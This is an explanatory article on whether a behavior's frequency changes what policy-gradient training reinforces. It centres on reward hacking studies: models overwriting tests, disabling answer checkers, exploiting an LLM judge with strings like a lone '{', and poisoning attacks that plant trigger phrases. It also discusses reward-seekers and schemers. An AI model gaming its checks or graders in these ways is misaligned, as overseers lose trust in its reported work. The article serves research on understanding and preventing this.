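# Does the frequency of a behavior change what gradient descent reinforces?

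## How policy-gradient training reinforces behavior

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The algorithm is usually a policy gradient method, which raises the probability of sampled outputs that scored above average and lowers the probability of those that scored below. It uses gradient descent, the procedure used to train nearly all neural networks, which computes how each weight affects a numerical objective and then moves every weight slightly in the direction that improves it.

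Graders sometimes reward behavior that nobody wanted. For example, a model asked to write a program may pass by overwriting the tests. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the intended task. Such behavior can be rare, appearing in one training run out of many, or in one episode (one attempt at one task) in a thousand. Researchers then have very few examples from which to study how the model learns the behavior and what else it learns along with it. They commonly respond with amplification, deliberately making the behavior more frequent, for instance with a prompt that invites it or with demonstrations. Whether findings from the amplified run apply to the rare case depends on whether gradient descent reinforces frequent and infrequent behavior in the same way.

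### The trouble with rare behavior

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes how hard reward hacking can be to produce. The group built about 750 coding problems, each with a checker that one of 26 kinds of exploit could fool. It then trained models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 family on these problems with reinforcement learning, varying the number of turns, the mix of exploits and the training settings. Hacking rose very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told the models to look for hacks, and the group thought such a prompt was too unlike ordinary coding training to be informative.

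So it switched to supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given examples, and used 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit. After this training, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B were similarly able to find exploits when asked, but GPT-OSS was much more likely to use them unasked. On 13 other types, both models found about 35% of the exploits when the prompt asked for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the time and Qwen less than 5%.

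In later work, EleutherAI tried to estimate exploit rates while they were still tiny. It started the model's reasoning with text that leaned toward an exploit, counted how often an exploit followed, and weighted each case by how likely the model was to write that opening unprompted. At the first checkpoint of a fine-tuning run, this method gave an estimate of 3 in a billion, while direct sampling gave a rate of about 3 in 10,000. The estimate fell short because early exploits mostly did not begin with any thought of exploiting. Of 56 exploits at checkpoint 15, 62.5% had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning, compared with 16.7% of 192 at checkpoint 44. Exploits looked accidental when they were rare and deliberate only once they were common, so openings that expressed a deliberate plan to exploit missed the way early exploits usually arose. The elicited sample therefore misdescribed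 the rare behavior, although this was supervised training and a missing word is weak evidence of a missing motive.

Amplification may also change the form of a hack. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and write access to the file that checks the answer. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate a dataset with 1.2% hacking examples, and during reinforcement learning it disabled the checker in nearly all its hacks. A 3-billion-parameter model that discovered hacking by itself changed the target number instead. The models also differed in size, so the comparison only suggests that the demonstrations determined the method.

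The amount of broader misbehavior that accompanies reward hacking can also vary. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (2026), trained two large models to hack by reinforcement learning alone and found almost no broader misbehavior. Earlier, researchers at Anthropic found a good deal of it in a model they had first trained on documents describing the hacks.

### One update, term by term

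An episode starts with a prompt x. The model produces an output y, and the grader returns a reward r. Researchers call the model a policy in this setting, written π, because it assigns a probability to every possible output. With θ for the weights, the simplest policy-gradient update after one episode is

Δθ = η · A · ∇ log π(y | x), where A = r − b.

Here η is the step size, a small constant. The baseline b is an estimate of the average reward, and the advantage A is how much this episode's reward exceeded that average. The last factor is the gradient of the log-probability, a list with one entry per weight showing how much a small increase in that weight would raise the log-probability of the output the model produced. The update moves the weights along this gradient when the advantage is positive and against it when the advantage is negative. *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient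 Step Sizes* (Jordan, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) gives the same rule, known as REINFORCE, as an average over several episodes.

The update uses the gradient of the log-probability because it is computed from sampled outputs. Expected reward is the sum, over all outputs, of probability π times reward r, and its gradient is the sum of π · r · ∇ log π. The model samples each output with probability π, so sampling already supplies the first factor, and the update for each sample needs only r · ∇ log π. A common output therefore counts for more only because it comes up more often. Subtracting the baseline from the reward leaves the expected update unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to one, but it makes individual updates much less noisy.

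Many current systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same prompt and takes their mean reward as the baseline. If one of eight attempts earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the advantages are 7/8 for the success and −1/8 for each failure. The standard version also divides these by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives the method from the general policy-gradient formula and shows that when the reward comes only at the end, every token (word fragment) in an output gets the same advantage, so the filler in a solution gets as much credit as the decisive step.

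### Crediting a feature

The formula has no term for why the model produced an output. The reward depends only on the output, but the update changes the weights and, through them, the internal patterns, or features, that produced it. A feature might represent a context ("this task has visible tests") or something closer to a motive ("find out what the grader checks"). An update credits a feature to the extent that the update strengthens the feature's influence on the behavior.

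Suppose a model has two features with activations f₁ and f₂, and the behavior becomes more likely as w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ increases. After a rewarded episode, each weight rises in proportion to its feature's activation. If f₁ is 1 and f₂ is 0.5, w₁ grows twice as much as w₂. If a feature is inactive throughout the episode, its weight doesn't change. In a real network, the gradient also passes back through many layers, so training also changes the conditions under which features become active. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) formalizes the link between activations and reward by differentiating expected reward with respect to a hidden activation instead of a weight. This derivative measures how a small change in the activation would affect expected reward.

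Credit thus goes to whatever was active and connected to the output, whether or not it is the reason a designer would have preferred. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that different motivations can all lead to highly rewarded behavior. In *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, the research group Geodesic simulates a case where an aligned and a misaligned pattern of thought produce the same behavior in training but different behavior outside it. Runs that start with different mixtures of the two have the same training curve but generalize differently, so a reward curve cannot show which features got the credit.

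### The two-action case

The effect of frequency on the size of the update is easy to calculate when the model has only two options. Suppose the model chooses the behavior of interest with probability p and an ordinary alternative with probability 1 − p, and the behavior earns D more reward than the alternative. A single number z, the logit, determines p through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a larger z makes the behavior more likely.

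The average reward then lies pD above what the alternative earns. That makes the advantage of the behavior (1 − p)D and that of the alternative −pD. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p when the model samples the behavior and −p when it samples the alternative. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives the expected push on the logit, before multiplication by the step size:

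p · (1 − p)D · (1 − p) + (1 − p) · (−pD) · (−p) = p(1 − p)D.

Geodesic obtain the same result for any number of actions: the expected update to an action's logit is proportional to the action's probability times its advantage.

| Probability of the behavior | Its advantage when it occurs | Push from one occurrence | Expected push per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999D | 0.998D | 0.001D |
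| 1% | 0.99D | 0.98D | 0.0099D |
| 50% | 0.5D | 0.25D | 0.25D |
| 99% | 0.01D | 0.0001D | 0.0099D |

The expected update toward a behavior is about 25 times as large when the behavior occurs 50% of the time as when it occurs 1% of the time. A single occurrence, however, produces the largest update when the behavior is rare, because its reward beats the average by more and its probability has more room to grow. Osband notes in *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) that policy gradients scale each sample by its advantage, regardless of how probable the action was. The update therefore doesn't discount rare behavior, which grows slowly because it seldom occurs.

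The source of the push changes as well. At 1%, some 99% of it comes from episodes that contain the behavior. At 99% nearly all of it comes from the few episodes that contain the alternative, which score below average and lose probability. (This division depends on using the average reward as the baseline; the total does not.)

If the model follows the expected push continuously, it takes about 13 units of time to reach 50% from a start at 10%, 108 from 1% and 1,013 from 0.1%, where a unit is 1/(ηD). For small p, the delay is roughly proportional to 1/p. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured a similar relationship in a real model. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics with another language model as the judge, which would sometimes accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The untrained policy produced such strings in only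 19 of 174,760 responses, and control runs without amplification never learned to exploit them within 300 steps. The researchers therefore planted 14 patterns in the fine-tuning data at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. In all 12 main runs where a pattern took off, the first to do so was the one with the highest product of how often the policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it. The time to takeoff was almost exactly inversely proportional to that product.

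Starting frequency only partly determines whether training reinforces a behavior. Lyu and colleagues saw exploits take off on hard problems but never on easy ones. Few honest answers earn a reward on hard problems, so each accepted exploit scored further above its group's average and received about 2.6 times the advantage it did on easy problems. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 coding runs and recorded the step at which half of all outputs were hacks. A policy that hacked more at the start could take longer to reach that level, and repeated runs of one recipe reached it at different times. More samples per prompt could make runs reach it sooner, as expected of a method that learns from contrasts within a group, because at a 1% hack rate about 92% of groups of eight contain no hack.

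### Rate, count, variety and timing

Making a behavior more frequent can change its rate, count, variety, and timing all at once. If a behavior has a rate of one in a thousand in a run of 100,000 episodes, its count, the number of episodes in which training reinforces it, is about 100. Those episodes may come from a handful of tasks, so its variety, the number of distinct contexts, may be small, and most of them may fall late in the run. Amplifying the behavior to half of all episodes raises the count to 50,000, adds contexts, and starts reinforcement in the first batch. If the amplified model behaves differently, any of these changes could be the cause.

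Supervised training most clearly separates the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) hid documents in the training data that taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest saw over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but 100 documents were too few. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents, and their share of the data hardly mattered. Packing the documents into a few batches made each one less effective, perhaps because the number of successive updates matters more than the number of examples.

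Khalifa and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, but their experiment cannot support it. They kept the dataset at 2,000 examples, made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks, and found that higher shares led to earlier hacking. They attributed this to the ratio, but the number of hacking examples also rose, from 100 to 400. Ratio and count are even harder to separate in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own data and each success makes the next more likely. The exploits that Lyu and colleagues followed had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before their frequency rose sharply, which is consistent with a loose threshold in the count.

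Training in more varied environments may partly make up for a behavior's low starting frequency. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which reasoning about reward helps on every task and transfers between tasks better than task-specific skill. The less likely this reasoning is at the start, the more distinct environments training needs before it prevails over task-specific skill. The order of prompts also matters. Deng and colleagues reordered the same set of prompts, and the orderings they selected with their simulator delayed the dominance of hacking by 96.6% on average relative to four baseline orderings.

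Frequency changes how fast a model learns a behavior, but whether it also changes what the model learns is disputed. One argument that it does is that common behavior gets most of its reinforcement from gradients shared across many episodes, while rare behavior gets most of its reinforcement from gradients specific to a few, so training reinforces different features. Another is that a rewarded solution that is frequent early on becomes more likely than the alternatives and stays that way. The counterargument is that each update is the gradient of one sampled output weighted by its advantage. The behavior's frequency elsewhere affects that update only through the baseline and the current weights, so making the behavior more frequent mostly repeats the same reinforcement.

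## The case that rare and common behaviors are credited to different features

When an episode is rewarded, gradient descent credits several features at once. Some are specific to that episode, such as the name of a file. Others recur across many episodes, such as a representation of visible tests or a habit of working out what the grader checks. The first argument that frequency matters is that updates from a common behavior accumulate on the recurring features, while more of the credit for a rare behavior stays with the episode-specific ones. A behavior should therefore carry over to new situations more readily if it was common in training than if it was rare.

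Nobody appears to have stated this argument in full for reinforcement learning, so the version here is reconstructed from a hypothesis about supervised learning, the mathematics of simplified networks and a toy model of reinforcement learning. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) comes closest. Its central heuristic is that a model is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. If graders make the same mistake across many tasks, training reinforces goals that match the mistake, while a wider range of tasks removes many accidental correlations. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* suggests that the feature rewarded across tasks might be a kind of reasoning, such as thinking about how the grader will evaluate an answer. Such reasoning helps with hacking in many environments, so reinforcing it in one could bring it out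 in others. Neither work compares a rare behavior with a common one.

The credited feature matters because it determines what the model does outside training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes a reward-seeker, which wants reward for its own sake; a schemer, which wants reward only as a route to long-term power; and a "kludge" of local motives, such as hardcoding expected test results. In new situations, a capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to obtain reward, whereas a kludge would be unlikely to pursue strategies very different from those rewarded in training. If amplification produced a reward-seeker where there would otherwise have been a kludge, researchers would be studying a different kind of model from the one they wanted to understand.

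### Coherent gradients

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, asked why neural networks generalize from real data even though they are large enough to memorize random labels. Chatterjee proposed that training favors changes that help many examples at once over changes that help only a few. Similar examples have similar gradients, and the overall gradient is the sum of the gradients of all the examples, so it is strongest in the directions that many of them share. Weights move in proportion to the gradient, so they change fastest in those directions.

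Chatterjee illustrates this with two examples, a and b. Suppose there are two equally good ways to improve the network's answer on a, using separate parts of the network, and likewise for b. One of these ways is common to both examples, and the others are specific to each. The total gradient is then

g = g(a only) + 2 · g(shared) + g(b only).

The shared change gets twice the push of either specific change, although for each example taken alone it was no better.

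The effect grows with the number of examples. If m examples have gradients of equal length that point in unrelated directions, the squared length of their sum is m times that of one gradient. If the gradients are identical, it is m² times as large. For a small step, the total loss (the error that training reduces) falls in proportion to this squared length. A thousand examples with identical gradients therefore reduce the loss a thousand times as fast as a thousand with unrelated gradients.

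To test the hypothesis, Chatterjee used MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and randomly reshuffled the labels of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. An image with a random label has little in common with the others, so the network has to learn it mostly separately. The network eventually fit every version of the data perfectly, but it learned the correct labels faster than the reshuffled ones, and it learned the correct ones more slowly when fewer of them remained. Earlier work had found that networks can learn from data in which wrong labels greatly outnumber right ones, provided there are enough right ones. Chatterjee argues that the hypothesis also explains this finding, in which case the number of consistent examples matters more than their share of the data.

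The evidence is indirect. The experiments used supervised learning, a small network and one easy dataset, and Chatterjee describes one direct comparison of gradients early in training as only somewhat significant. Which examples count as similar also changes as the network learns. The evidence is harder still to apply to rare behavior, because the adding up of similar gradients is easiest to see within a large batch, where they combine in one step. A behavior that occurs once in a thousand episodes will seldom appear twice in the same batch, so its gradients have to accumulate over many steps while the rest of training changes the network. Chatterjee expects the mechanism to work in small batches too, but the experiments don't show whether it does.

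### A numerical case

The two-example case extends to any number of episodes. Suppose training reinforces a behavior in k episodes, each from a different context. Each episode contributes one unit along a direction u that all the episodes share and one unit along a direction of its own, at right angles to u and to all the others. The total update is

k · u + v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ.

The squared length of the update from k episodes is k² + k, and the shared part contributes k² of that. The shared part's fraction is therefore k²/(k² + k) = k/(k + 1), which is half for one episode, 10/11 for ten and 100/101 for a hundred.

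To a first approximation, an update changes the log-probability of the behavior in a given context by the update's overlap (inner product) with that context's gradient. For a context that was in training, the overlap is k + 1, with k from the shared direction and 1 from the context's own direction. For a new context with only the shared feature, it is k. After one episode, the log-probability therefore changes half as much in the new context as in the trained one, and after a hundred it changes almost equally in both.

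In this example, frequency seems to broaden what the model learns because every episode comes from a different context. Suppose instead that the k episodes are split evenly among c contexts. Episodes from the same context now also share that context's specific direction, which accumulates k/c units. The squared update is k² + k²/c, and the part shared across all contexts makes up c/(c + 1) of it, a fraction that depends on the number of contexts but not on the number of episodes.

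| Reinforced episodes | Distinct contexts | Shared part of the squared update | Movement in trained contexts | Movement in new contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10/11 | 11 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 100/101 | 101 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 10/11 | 110 | 100 |
| 100 | 1 | 1/2 | 200 | 100 |

The variety of contexts determines how credit is divided among features. A hundred episodes from one narrow context divide it in the same proportions as a single episode. They produce a larger update, which makes the behavior stronger everywhere, but it is still only half as strong in a new context as in the old one. The behavior's rate doesn't affect the division either, because adding ordinary episodes whose gradients are at right angles to all these directions leaves every number in the table unchanged.

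Frequency still matters indirectly, because amplifying a behavior usually adds contexts as well as episodes. But if researchers amplify it by repeating the same few tasks, this version of the argument implies that it will generalize no further, relative to its strength in training, than if it had stayed rare.

### Behavior that occurs only in certain contexts

Rare behavior is often rare because it depends on unusual circumstances. For example, a model can overwrite tests only if it can see and edit them. Any feature that represents those circumstances is active whenever the behavior earns a reward, so gradient descent reinforces that feature as well as any more general motive for the behavior. Training in other circumstances can then reinforce the two differently.

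Suppose the tendency to hack is the sum of a general weight, which applies to every task, and a marker weight, which applies only to tasks with visible tests. Each of 100 successful hacks on tasks with visible tests raises both weights by 1. Hacks fail on tasks with hidden tests, and each of 80 failed attempts lowers the general weight by 1. The marker weight has then risen by 100 and the general weight by only 20, so most of the credit has gone to the marker. The tendency to hack has grown by 120 where tests are visible and by 20 where they are hidden. Reinforcing honest answers on tasks with hidden tests can have the same effect, because it also makes hacking less likely there.

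The separation depends on episodes outside the special circumstances lowering the general weight. Without those corrections, both weights would stand at 100 and neither would be favored. A hack that succeeds on nearly every task has no marker to receive the credit. A researcher who amplifies a hack by making it work everywhere removes the corrections that would have tied the rare version to its circumstances.

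More training doesn't help an agent distinguish between two features that always occur together. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which an agent received a reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Running right led to the coin in every episode, so every gradient supported it.

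### The neural race

The numerical case treats the features as fixed, but in a real network they develop during training. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, studied how shared and separate features develop in a gated deep linear network, a simplified network whose learning they could solve mathematically. Each layer only multiplies and adds, but switches determine which pathways are active for each input. The researchers set the switches in advance and trained the weights to reduce squared error.

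Their main example has M kinds of input and M kinds of output, and therefore M² possible routes from an input to an output. The network could learn each route through a dedicated pathway or send several through a shared one. If P routes pass through the same hidden pathway, its weights grow according to

rate of B₁ = (√P / M²) · B₂B₁ · E

rate of B₂ = (P / M²) · B₁² · E, where E = S − B₂B₁²D.

Here B₁ is the strength of the input and output layers, and B₂ is the strength of the hidden layer. S measures how strongly the input predicts the correct output, D measures how much the input varies, and E is the remaining error. With ten kinds of input and ten of output, there are 100 routes. Compared with a pathway that serves one route, a pathway that serves all 100 has a factor 100 times as large in its hidden layer and ten times as large in its outer layers. Because the error drives all learning,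 a fast pathway that removes it leaves slower pathways little to learn from. The researchers therefore describe training as a race in which the pathway with the most sharing comes to dominate.

The shared solution dominated reliably only when training covered enough routes. At about 40% coverage, the network learned it fast enough for it to dominate, and also performed well on routes it had never seen. Saxe and colleagues found about the same threshold when they transformed inputs and outputs to build 1,600 tasks from photographs and 10,000 from handwritten digits. When the network trained on only a few outputs for each input, it fit them but did poorly on new combinations. These results support the role of variety in the numerical case and also indicate that the advantage of sharing can compound as training goes on.

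Frequency also affects learning directly, because the signal that trains a pathway is proportional to the probability that the pathway is active. A rarely used pathway therefore learns slowly, but every behavior that uses the pathway counts toward that probability. If a rare hack can use a feature that thousands of ordinary tasks have already strengthened, such as careful attention to what the tests require, gradient descent may credit the hack largely to that general feature. The simple argument that rare behavior is credited to narrow features therefore holds only for features that other behavior doesn't train.

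The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives an intuitive account of the same result: solutions that apply to more instances get more frequent and more consistent updates. It also suggests why networks might keep rare cases separate. A penguin differs from other birds in many ways, so forcing it into the general pattern for birds could distort that pattern. Memorizing it as an exception protects what the network has learned about other birds. A hack that contradicts the model's usual behavior might likewise become an exception, although the essay doesn't discuss hacking.

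The race also depends on the size of the initial weights. Shared representations appeared only when the weights started small. With large initial weights, the networks fit their training data without changing their internal features much, and they failed on untrained routes. Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a pretrained network, which resembles neither of these random starting points. It may select among existing features more than it builds new ones. If so, how available those features are at the start could matter more than how fast they would have grown from scratch.

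### General circuits and forgetting

Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, reached a similar conclusion by considering circuits, the small groups of connected components that carry out particular computations inside a network. A language model that has to memorize two facts could use a separate circuit for each or a single circuit for both. Pope argues that gradient descent favors the single circuit because both examples reinforce it. The single circuit counts as more general because it gives correct answers on more of the training data, even if it merely memorizes them.

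Pope adds that training weakens circuits that the current example doesn't use. Every other example can weaken a specialized circuit that serves only one, while a general circuit is reinforced more often. This is the only part of the argument in which a behavior's rate matters in itself. Suppose that each unrelated episode erased 0.1% of a specialized feature's strength. A feature reinforced once every thousand episodes would lose about 63% between reinforcements, while one reinforced every second episode would lose almost nothing. The rare behavior would then survive mainly through features that other training also reinforces, so its credit would be broader, which is the opposite of what adding up gradients predicts. However, forgetting may be weak for very distinctive features, since models learned the trigger phrase that Souly and colleagues planted almost regardless of how much clean text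 surrounded the poisoned documents.

Pope proposed the hypothesis to explain grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and much later begins to answer new examples correctly. On this account, specialized circuits gradually merge into more general ones. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this is probably how most networks learn but is not what happens in grokking. In the simple arithmetic tasks where researchers discovered grokking, there may be only two solutions, memorization and the true rule, with nothing in between. Shah agreed that each memorized item gets little reinforcement, because only one data point reinforces it. But after memorization, the errors and gradients are small, which could make even a sudden discovery of the rule look slow.

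Shah suggested raising the learning rate once grokking had begun, to test whether small gradients alone were slowing it. Tom Lieberum, another commenter, tried this on modular addition, and a tenfold increase shortened the remaining phase from about 1,700 steps to 150. On a task about combining permutations, no increase helped. In Pope's runs, a fiftyfold increase sped up generalization, but a tenfold increase prevented the model from fully generalizing. Shah took the mixed results as some evidence against his own account, though Pope had already said that faster convergence wouldn't favor either side. Pope had not tested the hypothesis that general circuits prevail because they are reinforced more often, and was unsure how anyone could isolate that effect.

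### Extractability and evidence

An early experiment with reinforcement learning on a language model bears more directly on the argument. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small model, to continue film reviews. A target feature of the prompt determined whether positive or negative text earned the reward. In one task, the model earned the reward by writing positively if a rating at the start of the prompt was above 6 out of 10. An irrelevant feature, the word "review" before the rating, usually appeared together with the target, so the model could earn a high reward on most prompts by relying on the wrong feature.

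The researchers tested two influences on which feature the model would use. The first, extractability, is how easily the model can detect a feature before fine-tuning. They measured it by training a classifier to recognize the feature and calculating how many bits it took to describe the result, with fewer bits meaning easier detection. The second, evidence, is the share of training prompts that contain the irrelevant feature without the target feature. These prompts show that the irrelevant feature doesn't determine the reward.

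When the two features always appeared together, the model tended to rely on the target if it was relatively easy to extract. The harder the target was to extract, the more counterexamples training needed before the model stopped being misled by the irrelevant feature. Three harder targets needed counterexamples in 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts. The frequency of counterexamples thus affected which feature the reward reinforced.

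Even so, the model did not always learn the intended rule. Results were mixed on prompts that contained only the target, a kind of prompt it had never seen in training. The researchers suggest that it may have learned separate responses to the three kinds of training prompt. With the hardest target and many counterexamples, it apparently stopped looking for the target and wrote negative text regardless. Only a quarter of the prompts in that case contained the target, and the model did worse on them. The number of counterexamples also rose along with their share. The experiment varied how often certain prompts appeared, not how often the model chose a certain behavior, so it supports the claim that training frequency can redirect credit but not the claim that a behavior's own frequency does.

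To add extractability to the numerical case, suppose each context's own direction is a times as strong as the shared one. The shared part of the squared update is then c/(c + a²), where c is the number of contexts. If a is 3, the shared part is 10% with one context, 53% with ten and 92% with a hundred, so variety makes a large difference. If a is 1/3, the shared part is already 90% with one context. In a capable model that readily represents what a grader wants, a general feature could therefore get most of the credit for a single hack, and making the hack more common would change little. How strongly frequency affects credit depends on which features were easy to use at the start.

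### When a general motive beats local skills

The toy model in *Physics of RL*, which links the number of training environments to the rise of reward-seeking, applies these ideas to reinforcement learning. It divides episodes into those in which the model reasons about getting reward and then acts on that reasoning, and those in which it doesn't. In one environment, the expected reward is

R = p · s + (1 − p) · l.

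Here p is the reward-seeking propensity, the probability that the model reasons about reward. The reward-seeking skill s is the average reward when it does, and the local skill l is the average reward when it doesn't. A local skill is any task-specific way of scoring well, which could include a memorized hack.

Each of these quantities lies between 0 and 1 and depends on an underlying number through the same S-shaped curve that turned a logit into a probability in the two-action case. Call these numbers z for p, x for s and y for l. Following the gradient of R gives

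rate of z = α · p(1 − p)(s − l)

rate of x = β · p · s(1 − s)

rate of y = γ · (1 − p) · l(1 − l).

The constants α, β and γ are learnabilities, which set how quickly each quantity responds to training. The equation for z is the expected push from the two-action case, with the skill gap s − l as the difference in reward. In the other two equations, each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it.

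When reward-seeking is rare, training initially pushes much harder on local skill than on reward-seeking. Suppose p is 1%, s is 0.6, l is 0.3 and all learnabilities are 1. The push on z is then about 0.003 and the push on y about 0.21, which is about 70 times as large. Local skill catches up before the model has learned to reason about reward often, which removes the skill gap and the pressure toward reward-seeking. Reward-seeking can still win in a single environment if it has a large enough initial advantage and local skill improves slowly, or if reward-seeking skill improves fast enough to create an advantage.

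In the toy model, learning in one environment also moves the corresponding quantities in others, and this transfer can change the outcome. With n identical environments and a transfer of t between each pair, the push on a quantity is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)t. If reasoning about reward transfers fully and local skill doesn't transfer at all, the push on reasoning about reward becomes n times as large while the push on local skill stays the same. The critical diversity is the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins.

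With the starting values above, full transfer of reward-seeking and its skill, and no transfer of local skill, the equations predict that local skill wins with 30 environments and reward-seeking wins with 50. If the initial propensity is 0.1% instead of 1%, local skill wins with 300 environments and reward-seeking wins with 500. As long as the propensity is small, the result depends only on its product with the number of environments, so a tenfold lower propensity means reward-seeking needs ten times as many environments to win. *Physics of RL* likewise finds that the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. The boundary had a similar form in simulations where environments differed and transfer weakened as they became less alike.

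In the example with 50 environments, amplifying the starting propensity from 0.1% to 1% leads the model to seek reward instead of relying on local skills, even though the tasks and rewards are the same. But this depends on how often the model reasons about the grader, and a researcher might amplify the hack without amplifying that reasoning. Demonstrations of a particular exploit that contain no thought about the grader could strengthen a local skill instead and make the model less likely to end up seeking reward.

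*Physics of RL* offers its model as a source of hypotheses, and nobody has shown that real training follows its equations. The model sorts every episode into one of two types, treats reward-seeking as a single quantity, and adds up transfer from different environments linearly. It also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help when the AI does think about reward, although much programming skill would surely be useful either way. The prediction about diversity also requires reward-seeking to help on average and to transfer at least as well as local skill. Commenters on the post objected that reasoning about reward has a downside that might outweigh its benefit if the AI needs the local skill anyway, and that a task-specific motive might direct attention to the best strategy more effectively than a general one.

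As a test, the post proposes fine-tuning a model to reason about reward more often, training it with reinforcement learning on single environments and then on groups of them, and checking whether it needs less of this initial boost when it trains on more environments. The post also proposes measuring directly whether reward-seeking skill transfers better than local skill.

Existing results address parts of this prediction. In a study by the AI safety organization Apollo Research with OpenAI, Højmark and colleagues tested whether models change their behavior to match what they believe a grader prefers. They reported a sensitivity of 24% in an earlier checkpoint of one model and 40% in the later version. In GPT-OSS 120B, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33% in the unmodified model and 86% in a version trained to reward hack. A general tendency to follow the grader can therefore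 grow during reinforcement learning, but these comparisons don't show whether the number of environments caused the growth.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models on a diverse set of hackable coding tasks and found less sign of a general motive. Their models hacked more often in some unfamiliar environments, but the increases were uneven. In a maze task, for instance, a model could exploit the reward function if it found the file containing it, but it often didn't look very hard. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a toolkit of hacks and only a weak drive to use them. They suggest that the tasks may not have been varied enough for a general drive to develop, but they also consider the opposite explanation, that a wide variety of hacks kept the models from forming a single identity as a reward hacker. The numerical case is consistent with both explanations. Using one exploit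 in many contexts strengthens whatever those uses share. Many unrelated exploits, however, may have little in common except the search for an exploit, and a model that stops after trying its first idea gets little practice at searching.

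## The case that frequency early in training decides the outcome

A task often has several solutions that earn about the same reward, such as two ways of passing a test or two motives for trying to pass it. If the model samples one of them slightly more often, that solution is rewarded more often, and each success makes it more common still. A small early lead could grow until one solution has displaced the rest. Researchers who make a solution more common at the start may therefore change which one the model ends up with, even if each update works as it did before.

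### High and low path dependence

The argument requires path dependence, which means that the final model depends on the order and details of training as well as on the objective and data. If path dependence is high, the circuits that a network learns first survive and shape what it learns later. As in the neural race, an early circuit may leave little error for an alternative to learn from. Two slightly different runs can then produce models that behave differently in unfamiliar situations. If path dependence is low, training reaches much the same result whatever the network learned first, and new circuits often replace old ones late in training. The talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* analyzed the two cases separately because researchers understood too little about which solutions training favors to tell which case is right.

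Making a hack common early could change the outcome of training if path dependence is high. If it is low, training would mostly reach the same outcome sooner. The degree of path dependence may vary between training methods, and even between properties of a model.

Evidence from pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, is mixed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models whose training differed only in the random seed, which fixes the random choices in a run. The predictions first became more similar, then diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never did. The models also agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones, so what a model learns about rare things may depend more on the random choices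 in its run. This was supervised training on a fixed body of text, whereas in reinforcement learning an early difference also changes the later training data.

### How a lead grows

Geodesic demonstrated the feedback with a toy model that chooses among three actions. Each action has a logit z, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

πᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / S, where S is the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all the actions.

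As in the two-action case, the expected push on a logit is the action's probability times its advantage. With R for the average reward and η for the step size, the logit changes at

rate of zᵢ = η · πᵢ · (rᵢ − R).

Two actions with the same reward always have the same advantage, so the logit of the more common one grows faster. This widens the gap between their logits, which makes their growth differ even more at the next update.

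Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, found a change of variable that makes the growth easy to calculate. Let uᵢ = exp(−zᵢ), which is small for a likely action. Then

rate of uᵢ = −η · (rᵢ − R) / S.

The action's own probability has dropped out. If two actions earn the same reward, their u values fall at the same rate, so the difference between them never changes. The ratio of their probabilities is

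π₁ / π₂ = u₂ / u₁ = 1 + (u₂ − u₁) / u₁.

The numerator of the last fraction is constant and the denominator shrinks, so the ratio rises throughout training. The sum of all the logits is also constant, because the probability-weighted advantages add up to zero.

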